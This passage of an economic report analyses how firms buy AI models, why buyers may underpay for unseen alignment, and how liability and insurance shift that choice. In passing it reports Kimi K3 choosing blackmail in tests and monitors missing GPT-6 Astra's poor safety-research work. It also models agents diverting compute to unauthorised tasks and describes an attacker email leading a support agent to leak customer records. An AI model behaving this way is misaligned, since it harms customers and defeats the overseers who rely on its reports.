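|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 凤凰网 | Developers and companies worldwide | Tokens | Chinese models: 55% (November) |
| Databricks | Blake | Databricks' enterprise customers | Tokens | Open-weight models: 30.9% (November) |
| Vercel's router | Vercel | Customers' AI products | Tokens and dollars | Open-weight models: 29% of tokens, under 4% of spending (June) |
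| Menlo's survey | Menlo Ventures | Almost 400 US decision-makers | Tokens and dollars | Open models: 19% of tokens, 4% of spending (September) |
| Ramp's index | Ramp | US businesses on Ramp | Paying firms | Platforms: 6.4% of AI buyers (August) |

US companies on OpenRouter sent up to 46% of their tokens to Chinese models, while about 6% of AI-buying firms on Ramp paid for any model-serving platform. Both figures would be correct if, among 1,000 firms that buy AI, 60 used a router and sent 46% of their router traffic to Chinese models. The 46% would exclude the other 940 firms.

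Prices widen the gap further when the comparison is with dollars. If cheap models handle a share s of tokens and cost r times as much per token as the others, their share of spending is

sr / (sr + 1 − s)

In Menlo's survey, open models' share of tokens (s) was 0.19. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70, so the price ratio (r) was also about 0.19. The formula gives open models 4% of spending, which matches Menlo's figure. At the same price ratio, even a 46% share of tokens would account for only about 14% of spending.

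Firms also use cheap models for the work that takes the most tokens. Agents accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in Menlo's report, and a firm can save the most by moving such work to cheaper models first.

The support desk could appear in all of these records. If it sends the simple 80% of its tasks to the cheaper model, that model handles most of the tasks but accounts for only $80,000 of the $176,000 annual model bill, or 45%. Ramp would count the firm as a customer of the better-tested model's developer and, if it used a router, also as a platform customer. The developer count alone would not show that the firm had moved most of its tasks to the cheaper model.

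Menlo's figures are probably the most accurate for the average American company. In them, open models account for about a fifth of tokens but only 4% of spending. Databricks' November figure suggests the token share has risen since.

### The $24.8 billion that buyers appeared to waste

Many buyers stayed with expensive models in 2025, which puzzled economists. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned 96% of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much per token and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on GPQA also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

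Nagle and Yue first tested whether price and ability could explain which models people used. Their main equation was

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ (benchmark scores) + β₃ (open) + error

β₃ measures how much less use an open model gets than a closed one with the same price and scores. Their estimates ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means 63% to 88% fewer tokens. The result was no longer statistically significant when they let benchmark scores matter differently for open and closed models.

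Nagle and Yue then calculated what buyers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less per token. Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Where such an alternative existed, they recalculated spending as if all of the closed model's traffic had moved to it. Spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several alternatives, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025 to get $24.8 billion in forgone savings. Other estimates of the market and the saving gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

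The market estimate looks high. Nagle and Yue extended a mid-year figure from Menlo by assuming exponential growth. A month later, Menlo put total company spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion, including $19 billion for finished applications. If models accounted for all of the remaining $18 billion, the same method would give about $13 billion. The true figure could be higher, because application makers pay some of their revenue to model developers and Menlo excludes consumer spending.

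The percentage is also a doubtful measure of what firms could save. Nagle and Yue compared prices per token rather than costs per completed task, and a higher score on one benchmark does not guarantee better work on a firm's own tasks. They note that some buyers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Much of the apparent waste may therefore come from using old models, whether open or closed. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but the paper states these limits plainly.

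### Whether the premium pays for assurance

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for the pattern but cannot separate their effects. Buyers may not know about better models, may prefer a familiar brand, may be deterred by switching costs, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. Three more reasons concern assurance. Closed models may be better aligned in ways that benchmarks miss, an established supplier gives buyers someone to hold liable, and firms may worry that a foreign model or an unfamiliar host will leak their data.

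To the extent that these three explanations hold, buyers got something for part of the money counted as "savings" they missed. In the support desk example, suppose the cheaper model had scored higher on a public benchmark. Under Nagle and Yue's method, the whole $380,000 difference between the two model bills would count as forgone savings. But switching would cost the firm $500,000 in the first year through extra failures, migration and an alignment check, so a careful manager would not switch.

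Taboga similarly argues that assurance matters more than capability to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, which need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold to a contract. These customers are also the least likely to use OpenRouter, so other users paid most of the premium in Nagle and Yue's data.

Some details in the study fit poorly with assurance as the main explanation. Grok Code Fast 1 was one of the closed models whose users could apparently have found something better and cheaper. Its developer, xAI, received an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so these users were not paying for an extensive public safety record. The better and cheaper alternatives also included OpenAI's gpt-oss, so some OpenAI customers could have saved money without leaving a developer they already trusted.

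Later events also suggest that many OpenRouter users valued assurance less than the price difference. The big four's closed models fell from 62% to 23% of traffic in the first half of 2026, and their competitors' safety records did not improve enough to explain the drop. But the volume of traffic to those closed models nearly tripled, so the customers who paid for assurance in 2025 may have kept paying for it while new bulk work, which never needed much assurance, went to other models. Platform totals cannot show which explanation is right, but records that tracked individual firms could.

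### Whether lower prices attract more use

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted models' use on OpenRouter against the price users paid per token after discounts for cached text. The fitted line was nearly flat, suggesting that cheap models attracted hardly more use than expensive ones. This does not necessarily mean that buyers care little about price.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that a 1% change in price causes when everything else stays the same. A comparison across models cannot measure it, because models differ in more than price. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs 10 cents, and each handles a trillion tokens a week. A line through the two points is flat, but that doesn't show that price has no effect on use. The expensive model may do work that the cheap one can't, and its use might double if its developer halved the price. The cheap model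 might lose nearly all of its customers if it cost $10. Demand can also affect prices, since a developer can charge more for a popular model.

A better test of price's effect would follow one unchanged model through a price cut and compare it with similar models whose prices stayed the same. Menlo's figures come closer to this than a single snapshot does, because they cover a year in which open models' average price fell by about two-thirds and their share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%. But developers also released much better open models that year, so lower prices can't account for all of the increase.

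Ramp's records suggest that firms care about price, at least at the top of the market. A month after its release, Claude Fable 5 was the most capable model on sale, but it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic. Some firms had set cheaper models as the company-wide default. Many of those cheaper models also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Ramp found that models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra were driving growth in use.

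### The reasons firms give

Executives do report safety as a reason for changing models. In a 2024 Menlo survey that Willison (2024) quoted, organisations changing models most often cited "security and safety considerations" (46%), ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). But a manager worried about leaked customer records and one worried about an agent inventing refund policies would both have chosen that answer, and the first worry is probably much more common. The survey also dates from a time when many of the switches were between closed models, such as from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

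Executives in a16z's survey who preferred closed models cited how quickly those models improved, their own shortage of AI specialists, and data security. Of the companies surveyed, 65% said they preferred established software suppliers because of trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of growing trust in the leading laboratories. The figure mainly measures whether companies trust developers with their data, and a developer can keep that data safe even if its model misbehaves.

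Firms that move to open-weight models tend to cite cost and control. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job Claude had done before. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' technology chief, said that companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Nolan adds that firms like being able to adapt the models and knowing that their data will not train a competing product. In this case, assurance about data use favours open weights.

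None of these reasons refers to the kind of evidence that CAISI or Concordia AI publishes, such as how often a model follows hidden instructions or resists being shut down. Some firms surely read such reports, but surveys have asked about safety so broadly that buyers who studied the test results would give the same answer as buyers who trusted a famous name.

### What the data leave out

None of these datasets records whether evidence about a model's alignment changed a purchase. This is the main gap, because firms that use closed models less may have weighed the evidence and accepted the risk, or may never have looked for any. A researcher might be able to use OpenRouter's daily counts to check whether GLM-5.2 lost users after CAISI published its assessment, compared with models of similar price and ability that nobody had assessed that month. But new models and price cuts arrive so often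 that a small effect would be hard to see, and a large one might come from firms reacting to headlines rather than to the results.

The datasets also sort models by the developer's nationality or by whether the weights are open, and neither is a good measure of how much scrutiny a model has received. In October, 6.3% of all businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. By comparison, 3.6% had paid for a model-serving platform in August. Some of SpaceXAI's customers may be paying for its applications rather than direct access to its models. Even so, this was one of the fastest shifts toward a developer with a poor record of disclosure, and a chart of Chinese or open-weight model use would miss it because SpaceXAI is American and its models are closed.

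Every series misses a good deal of use. Okta (2026), an index from a company that manages employees' logins, leaves out firms that reach models through internal gateways, cloud companies or hosting services. A model that a firm downloads and runs itself generates no router traffic and no payment to a model supplier. Moonshot was negotiating in August to offer Kimi K3 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Nolan. If those talks succeed, firms could use K3 without paying any of the platforms that Ramp counts.

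Model use is hardest to see when the model is inside purchased software. If a law firm bought access to Harvey's Kimi-based model, Ramp would record only a payment to Harvey. A survey would count the firm as a Kimi user only if the executive who answered knew that the product used Kimi. When a vendor like Harvey changes the underlying model, all of its customers switch too, most of them without making a decision that a survey could ask about.

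## Why buyers pay too little for safety they cannot see

Usage records cannot show whether firms consider alignment before they buy a model. Economic theory suggests that even firms that care about alignment will often pay too little for it. A buyer pays too little when it turns down a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, counting everyone's losses. Buyers may do this because they can't tell how well aligned a model is, because other people bear part of the harm, or because firms reward their managers for something other than safety.

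### Used cars and AI models

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average quality on offer then falls, and so does the amount buyers will pay.

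In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Suppose an owner values a car at $1,000 times its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At a price of $2,000, all owners are willing to sell, but the average car is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. If the price drops to $1,500, owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth $1,125 to a buyer. At any price p up to $2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of only ¾p to buyers, so nobody buys. If buyers could also see the quality, every car could sell at a price that benefits both sides.

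The same logic can discourage AI developers from working on alignment. Suppose firms would pay 30 cents more per task for a model they knew to be well aligned, and building and testing one costs a developer an extra 20 cents per task. If half of all models are well aligned and buyers can't tell which, they will pay only 15 cents extra for any model, so a careful developer loses 5 cents per task. If nine in ten models were well aligned, buyers would pay 27 cents extra, which covers the cost. But a developer that skipped the extra work would still collect the 27 cents and save 20.

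Akerlof notes that when buyers judge a product by its group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group. Firms do this when they judge a model by whether it is Chinese or open-weight. A Chinese developer that pays for thorough tests then shares the credit with Chinese competitors that paid for none, so it has less reason to pay for them.

The AI market does not fit Akerlof's model exactly. Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but an AI developer may not know how its own model behaves under pressure. For example, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. Akerlof shows that if buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about each car, trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. A market in which nobody knows which models are well aligned can therefore survive, although no developer earns more for a better-aligned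 model. The best-tested models have also stayed in the market. Their developers charge high prices and have many customers, partly because these models are also among the most capable.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. They asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Without any information about the systems, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little over the 30 rounds.

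Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the lemons also carried the high-accuracy label, much as a badly aligned model can have an excellent benchmark score. The labels improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but they helped less when lemons were very common. A high-accuracy label meant an 88% chance that the system was good when three of the ten systems were lemons, but only a 25% chance when nine were.

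Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed, so the experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market. They also measured quality by accuracy and training data rather than alignment. Participants were told after every decision whether it had been correct. Firms rarely get feedback about a model's alignment that quickly, so they would probably learn even less than the participants did.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge after use

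Akerlof's car owners learn about quality by driving, which makes cars what economists call experience goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), Darby and Karni's argument concerns experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the solution. A driver can tell that a car runs after a repair but not whether the repair was necessary, and even competing mechanics tend to prescribe more work than the car needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

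*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two meanings the term "credence goods" now has. In the first, which covers repair shops, customers don't know what they need but can see whether it worked. In the second, customers know what they want but can't see whether they got it. For instance, someone who buys tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods can't tell by taste how it was caught.

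Alignment is closer to the tuna. The support desk knows it wants an agent that follows the refund rules when nobody is checking, but after a year of good answers it has mostly learned about the answers that somebody checked. The credence-good account therefore fits alignment better than Akerlof's, in which ordinary use reveals quality. The tuna comparison isn't perfect, since a badly aligned model may eventually cause an incident that its owner notices.

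*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to language models as a credence good because buyers find it hard to verify the quality or quantity they receive. It finds that providers who bill by the token have a significant financial incentive to exploit this, and notes that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

### Losses that fall on other people

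Even a firm that knew exactly how a model behaved might choose too little safety, because it keeps the savings while its customers and strangers bear part of the harm. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

Suppose that a serious incident at the support desk costs $2 million in all. An attacker's email might, for example, get the agent to hand over thousands of customer records. The firm would pay for an investigation and lose some business, but its customers would have to deal with stolen identities, and other people might receive scam messages based on the data. Let λ be the average number of serious incidents a year that the cheaper model adds, L the total loss from each, and s the share of that loss that the firm bears. The cheaper model saves $230,000 a year, so

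the firm gains from switching if λ < 230,000 / (sL)

society gains if λ < 230,000 / L

If each incident causes a $2 million loss, switching harms society once it adds more than 0.115 incidents a year, or about one every nine years. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss, or $500,000, has a reason to stay with the better-tested model only if switching adds more than 0.46 incidents a year, or about one every two years. Between those two rates, the firm switches even though society loses. At 0.3 added incidents a year, the firm gains an average of $80,000 a year, while other people lose an average of $450,000.

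Both thresholds leave out the one-time $150,000 cost of switching. If the firm has to recover that cost within the first year, the thresholds fall to 0.04 and 0.16. Society's threshold may be lower still, because part of what the firm saves on its model bill is profit that the more expensive developer loses, which is a transfer between companies rather than a gain to society.

The firm seldom knows the incident rate. At a million tasks a year, the two thresholds correspond to one incident in 8.7 million tasks and one in 2.2 million, far too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. If incidents occur independently, the firm has an 89% chance of seeing none in a full year when the rate is 0.115 incidents a year, and a 63% chance when it is 0.46. After a year without incidents, the rate could still be above or below either threshold.

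Some harm reaches people with no connection to the firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms delegate computing power to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners did not authorise. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as the total amount diverted rises. Each investor in AI treats this risk as fixed because one firm's agents hardly change it, so firms together may install too much AI.

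In Pinter's model, prices limit the problem. When agents divert computing power, firms need fewer workers to go with what remains, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also value profit, they divert less. The shared risk weakens this effect by reducing the expected profit from useful work. In a two-industry example, one industry even invests too little in AI. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the single-industry version, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little added harm from the shared risk for now. The model therefore supports the logic of the externality better than it supports any claim about its present size. It also concerns how much AI a firm installs, not which models the firm chooses.

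### What the manager is paid to do

If a firm rewards the wrong thing, the person choosing its model may also pick one that is bad for the firm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

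Suppose a worker spends effort t₁ on a task that nobody can measure and t₂ on one that the employer can measure. The worker's pay is

αx + β

where x is measured performance, which depends only on t₂, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. The worker cares only about total effort, t₁ + t₂, not about how it is divided. Any positive bonus then makes an hour on the measured task more rewarding than an hour on the unmeasured one, so the worker sets t₁ to zero. If the job is worthless without some of t₁, the best bonus is none. A worker on a fixed wage will still make some effort and will divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. The homeowner also wants care and good advice, which are difficult to write into a contract.

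At the support desk, keeping the AI bill low is the measured task and preventing rare failures is the unmeasured one. Switching cuts the bill from $480,000 to $100,000, so a manager who receives 5% of the reduction earns $19,000. That bonus is based on the full $380,000 reduction, but the firm saves only $230,000 because correcting mistakes adds $150,000 to another department's wages. If the $200,000 alignment check comes out of the manager's budget, it looks like waste in any year without an incident. A manager paid this way gains from switching at any incident rate, even one well above the firm's threshold of 0.46.

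Real managers are less single-minded than this, since many take pride in their work and could lose their jobs after a disaster. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when effort on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the one that is measured can help both. An engineer who logs every request to find wasted tokens may notice strange behaviour in the same logs. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from other industries. Electronics firms, for instance, were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure.

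The theory also suggests some inexpensive remedies. A firm can weaken the bonus, restrict what the manager may do, or give the two tasks to different people. If each model needs approval from a security team that gains nothing from a lower bill, the manager can pursue savings without also judging the risk.

### Reputation, competition and large customers

Developers' desire for repeat business could discipline them even if courts did nothing. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyse markets in which only the threat of losing a customer's future business enforces a promise. They consider this most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. A judge would struggle to rule on taste, but the customer notices it at once. Customers may not notice whether a model is aligned, so their threat to leave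 is weaker.

In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, 936 participants traded a credence good under different rules. Sellers knew what each buyer needed and could provide something worse. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect on how well the market worked, but this is a weak test of public reputation because buyers knew only how a seller had treated them personally. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided insufficient quality. Requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality made a large difference.

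Public reputation could do much more. If 1,000 firms like the support desk used the same model and each had 0.115 additional incidents a year, together they would have about 115 additional incidents a year. By sharing what happened, they could learn in months what one firm might not learn in a decade. But they would have to report the incidents and trace them to the model, rather than to a host, a harness or a careless employee, before the developer replaced the model. Firms have little reason to publicise their own leaks, and customers who don't know which model a product uses cannot blame the model's developer. Reputation therefore probably works best for large developers that sell directly under their own names.

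*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of competition. In its model, several firms buy access to one AI model and pay for the accidents it causes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A firm that reduces its accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not reflect the full benefit of its safety work to customers.

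Tsoy's result depends on firms losing reputation or paying penalties when accidents happen, and it covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. It applies well to rude or wrong answers, which customers notice and complain about, but much less well to a leak whose victims never learn where it came from.

Large customers can run their own tests and spread the cost over many tasks. They also have bargaining power, since a few heavy spenders provide most of the leading developers' revenue in Ramp's data. If those customers insist that a model behave better, smaller customers that buy the same model benefit without paying for tests. But a bank that tests a model for its own use has no duty to publish the results, and it may solve a problem by adding a private safeguard that other customers never get. Large customers also test mainly for losses they would bear themselves.

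A firm could also use several models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user can, in theory, get the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model by consulting several that are misaligned in different ways. This requires some weighted mix of the developers' goals to come close to what the user wants. Models that share a fault don't cancel it out, and Gray Swan's contest showed that one attack can beat several models. If the support desk spent 10 cents per task to have a second cheap model check the work, the checks would cost $100,000 a year. The firm would recover that cost only if the checks prevented at least 0.2 incidents a year, while preventing 0.05 would be enough for society to benefit.

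### When a low price for assurance is right

Firms are right to pay little for assurance on much of the work they give to AI. Suppose the support desk used the cheaper model only to sort incoming messages by topic, and the worst plausible incident cost $20,000 instead of $2 million. If switching still saved $230,000 a year, it would benefit society unless it added more than 11.5 such incidents a year. A firm that insisted on the best-tested model for this job would probably waste money.

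The same is true of higher-stakes work if the cheaper model is nearly as safe. If it added 0.05 serious incidents a year, society would lose $100,000 from them and gain $230,000 from the switch. The $200,000 alignment check is worth its cost to society only if it prevents at least 0.1 serious incidents over the time the firm uses the model. Buyers who can't see safety may also pay too much for it by trusting a famous name whose models are no better, or they may avoid good products altogether. When Erlei and colleagues gave participants full information in a market with nine lemons in ten, participants avoided the lemons but used AI for only about 58% of decisions, although a system that was right 90% of the time was always available.

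Whether a job is low-stakes depends on the agent's permissions as well as its task. An agent that only sorts messages but can open the whole customer database could still cause the $2 million leak. A firm can often lower the stakes for less than the price of a better model by denying the agent access to records it doesn't need or requiring an employee to approve large refunds. The argument that firms underpay for safety is therefore strongest when an agent has broad permissions, its failures are rare, and the harm falls on people outside the firm.

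### What each remedy changes

Liability raises the share of the loss that the firm bears. If that share rose from a quarter to a half, the highest incident rate at which the support desk would switch would fall from 0.46 a year to 0.23. Full liability would lower it to society's threshold of 0.115. This assumes that the firm can pay the damages. It also assumes that the firm has some idea of the rate, because a manager who believes the rate is 0.05 will switch even under full liability.

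Purchasing rules change which models a firm can choose. They work regardless of what the firm believes or how it pays its managers, but a rule that excludes a model also blocks switches to it that would benefit everyone.

Insurance puts a price on the risk. At a rate of 0.3, an insurer would need to charge about $150,000 a year, before its own costs, to cover the support desk's quarter of the loss. The manager would see that charge in the first budget rather than after the first disaster, although an insured firm may also take less care (moral hazard). The firm would still switch, because the premium covers only the losses the firm would otherwise bear and is less than the $230,000 saving.

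Certification informs buyers, provided that it does not mainly attract the sellers with the most to hide. A firm that learned from a certificate that the rate was 0.6 would stay with its better-tested model, but at a rate of 0.3 it would switch anyway if it bore only a quarter of the loss.

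## How liability changes the choice

Suppose a new law raised the support desk's share of a $2 million incident from 25% to 75%, or $1.5 million. Switching to the cheaper model would then stop saving the firm money above about 0.15 added incidents a year (230,000 / 1,500,000), down from 0.46. That is close to 0.115, the point above which the switch is a net loss for society. But the law has this effect only if injured people can win their claims and the firm can pay them.

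### Fault and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. A customer whose records leaked would have to show, for example, that a reasonable firm would have tested its agent against hidden instructions. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Product liability is usually close to strict liability, because the injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

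A strictly liable firm must pay for the harm that remains after it has taken every sensible precaution, so it may decide not to use an agent for some jobs. A firm liable only for negligence can ignore that harm, because it owes nothing once it has taken due care.

Negligence also requires a court to decide what due care is. There is no settled standard for how much alignment testing a firm owes its customers before it lets an agent issue refunds. If courts accepted an ordinary quality trial as enough, skipping the $200,000 alignment check would add no legal risk.

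### From the injured person to the developer

Suppose the support agent leaks customer records to an attacker, and one of the customers loses money to identity theft. The attacker is probably impossible to find, but four other parties might have to pay.

| Party | Why it might have to pay | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | It held the records, chose the model and set the agent's permissions | It may not have the money |
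| Software vendor | It sold the agent and described what it would do | Its contract may cap or exclude the loss |
| Inference provider | It ran the model and any filters around it | It may disclaim warranties, and the fault may lie elsewhere |
| Developer | It trained the model | It may have no contract with the firm, or be in another country |

The customer will usually seek compensation first from the deploying firm, the only one of the four that the customer has dealt with. The firm can then try to recover its loss from its suppliers, but fault gets harder to prove further along the chain. A developer can argue that the firm gave the agent too much access, or that the host left out a filter. In the tests described earlier, Kimi K3 chose blackmail far more often on one host than on another, so a developer and a host could each plausibly blame the other.

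If the firm downloaded the weights for free and built the agent itself, it has no vendor or inference provider to sue. Its only agreement with the developer is the licence. If the developer is abroad, the firm has to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over a company that may only have posted a file online. If the firm wins, it may then have to ask a court in a country where the developer has assets to enforce the judgment. For most losses, suing would cost more than the firm would recover.

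A customer has the same claim against a firm whether the firm downloads a foreign model's weights or buys access to the model. A firm that downloads the weights carries more of the risk because it can't pass the cost on. If it buys access from an American host, it at least has a local company to sue, although the host's contract may promise very little.

### Indemnities and licences

Taboga lists contractual trust as one of the assets that protect established developers from open-weight competition. The indemnities described earlier cover intellectual-property claims, which are a small part of what can go wrong with an agent. Broader indemnities could make a well-tested model more attractive.

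Suppose the developer of the better-tested model agreed to pay $1 million towards each serious incident, and that this model causes 0.1 such incidents a year. The promise would be worth $100,000 a year to the support desk, which would lose it by switching. If the law put 75% of each loss on the firm, its stopping point would fall from 0.15 added incidents a year to about 0.09. That is below society's stopping point of 0.115, so the firm might refuse a switch that was worth making for society as a whole.

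But the developer would probably charge for such a promise. If it charged the full $100,000, the support desk would be back at 0.15. So an indemnity changes buyers' choices mainly when a developer can offer it for less than buyers think it is worth. A developer with good evidence that its model is safe can do that, so a buyer who can't judge alignment directly can learn something from the offer.

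Open-weight licences, by contrast, generally protect the developer from liability. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", disclaims every warranty and rules out liability for damages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which also disclaims warranties and limits liability, but lets a company that redistributes the software sell a warranty at its own risk. A host could therefore offer an indemnity on an open-weight model if customers would pay for one.

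A licence binds the firm that accepts it, but the customer whose records leaked never agreed to it and can still try to sue the developer directly. That customer faces the same problems of proof and distance as the firm.

### When the firm cannot pay

Even a generous indemnity is worth no more than the assets behind it. Suppose a small software vendor has $200,000 in assets and has promised to cover up to $1 million of losses for each of its 50 customers. If a flaw in the underlying model cost every customer $1 million, the vendor could pay each of them only $4,000.

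A party that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 in assets can lose only $30,000 in an accident that creates $100,000 of liability. If the chance of the accident is 10%, the expected penalty is $3,000 instead of $10,000. That person would not spend $5,000 on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would save society $10,000 in expected harm.

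The support desk's stopping point therefore depends on its assets, A, as well as on its legal share of the loss:

stopping point = 230,000 / (the smaller of sL and A)

If the firm has $600,000, raising its share from 25% to 75% lowers its stopping point only from 0.46 to 0.38. If it has $500,000 or less, the change in the law does not affect its choice. A large retailer with the same support desk would lower its stopping point to 0.15.

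Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a guardrail costs $90,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $2 million incident from 15% to 5%. It prevents an expected $200,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. A strictly liable firm with $700,000 in assets would save only 10% of $700,000, or $70,000, and would not buy it. Under negligence, if courts regarded the guardrail as due care, buying it would free the firm from liability. That would save the firm 15% of $700,000, or $105,000, so it would buy the guardrail.

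This example ignores that money spent on a guardrail is no longer available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money and not just effort, which reverses the ranking. The theory more firmly supports the general point that a firm with few assets has too little reason to be careful under either rule.

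### Why suppliers left the implant market

When a firm cannot pay, injured people look for someone else in its supply chain who can. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 amid many lawsuits over implants that had broken apart. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the product in total. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

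Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that kept selling required their customers to indemnify them and to prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

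To measure the effect on new products, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose problems could have reduced patenting directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This supports the view that the loss of materials, rather than a general loss of interest in implants, caused the decline. Polymer patenting did not fall, since medical implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

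In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later, but Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not an estimate of the law's effect. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year. That figure does not subtract the injuries patients avoided because fewer devices reached the market.

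Like DuPont, developers that give away weights earn little or nothing from each risky use. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, a supplier leaves a market when its expected legal costs exceed the most that customers would pay for its material. A free AI model brings in no payment, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh the reputation and hosted business that the developer gains from releasing it. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers could leave in this way, since harms are hard to predict and many firms building on large suppliers are start-ups that could go bankrupt.

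The comparison is weaker on who caused the harm. DuPont's polymer was a general-purpose material, and Vitek decided to use it in jaw implants. A model's own behaviour may injure someone, and often only its developer can correct that behaviour at the source. An exemption like the one in the 1998 law would suit a maker of chips or storage better than a developer of agents.

The implant case also appears to be unusual. Two earlier large-sample studies, which Galasso and Luo review, found that greater liability was associated with more research spending and more patenting on average. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits over medical devices did not slow firms' patenting and seemed to lead them to develop safer devices. Liability is most likely to drive away rich suppliers that earn very little from a use that could bring them very large claims.

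### Why hazardous work moved to small firms

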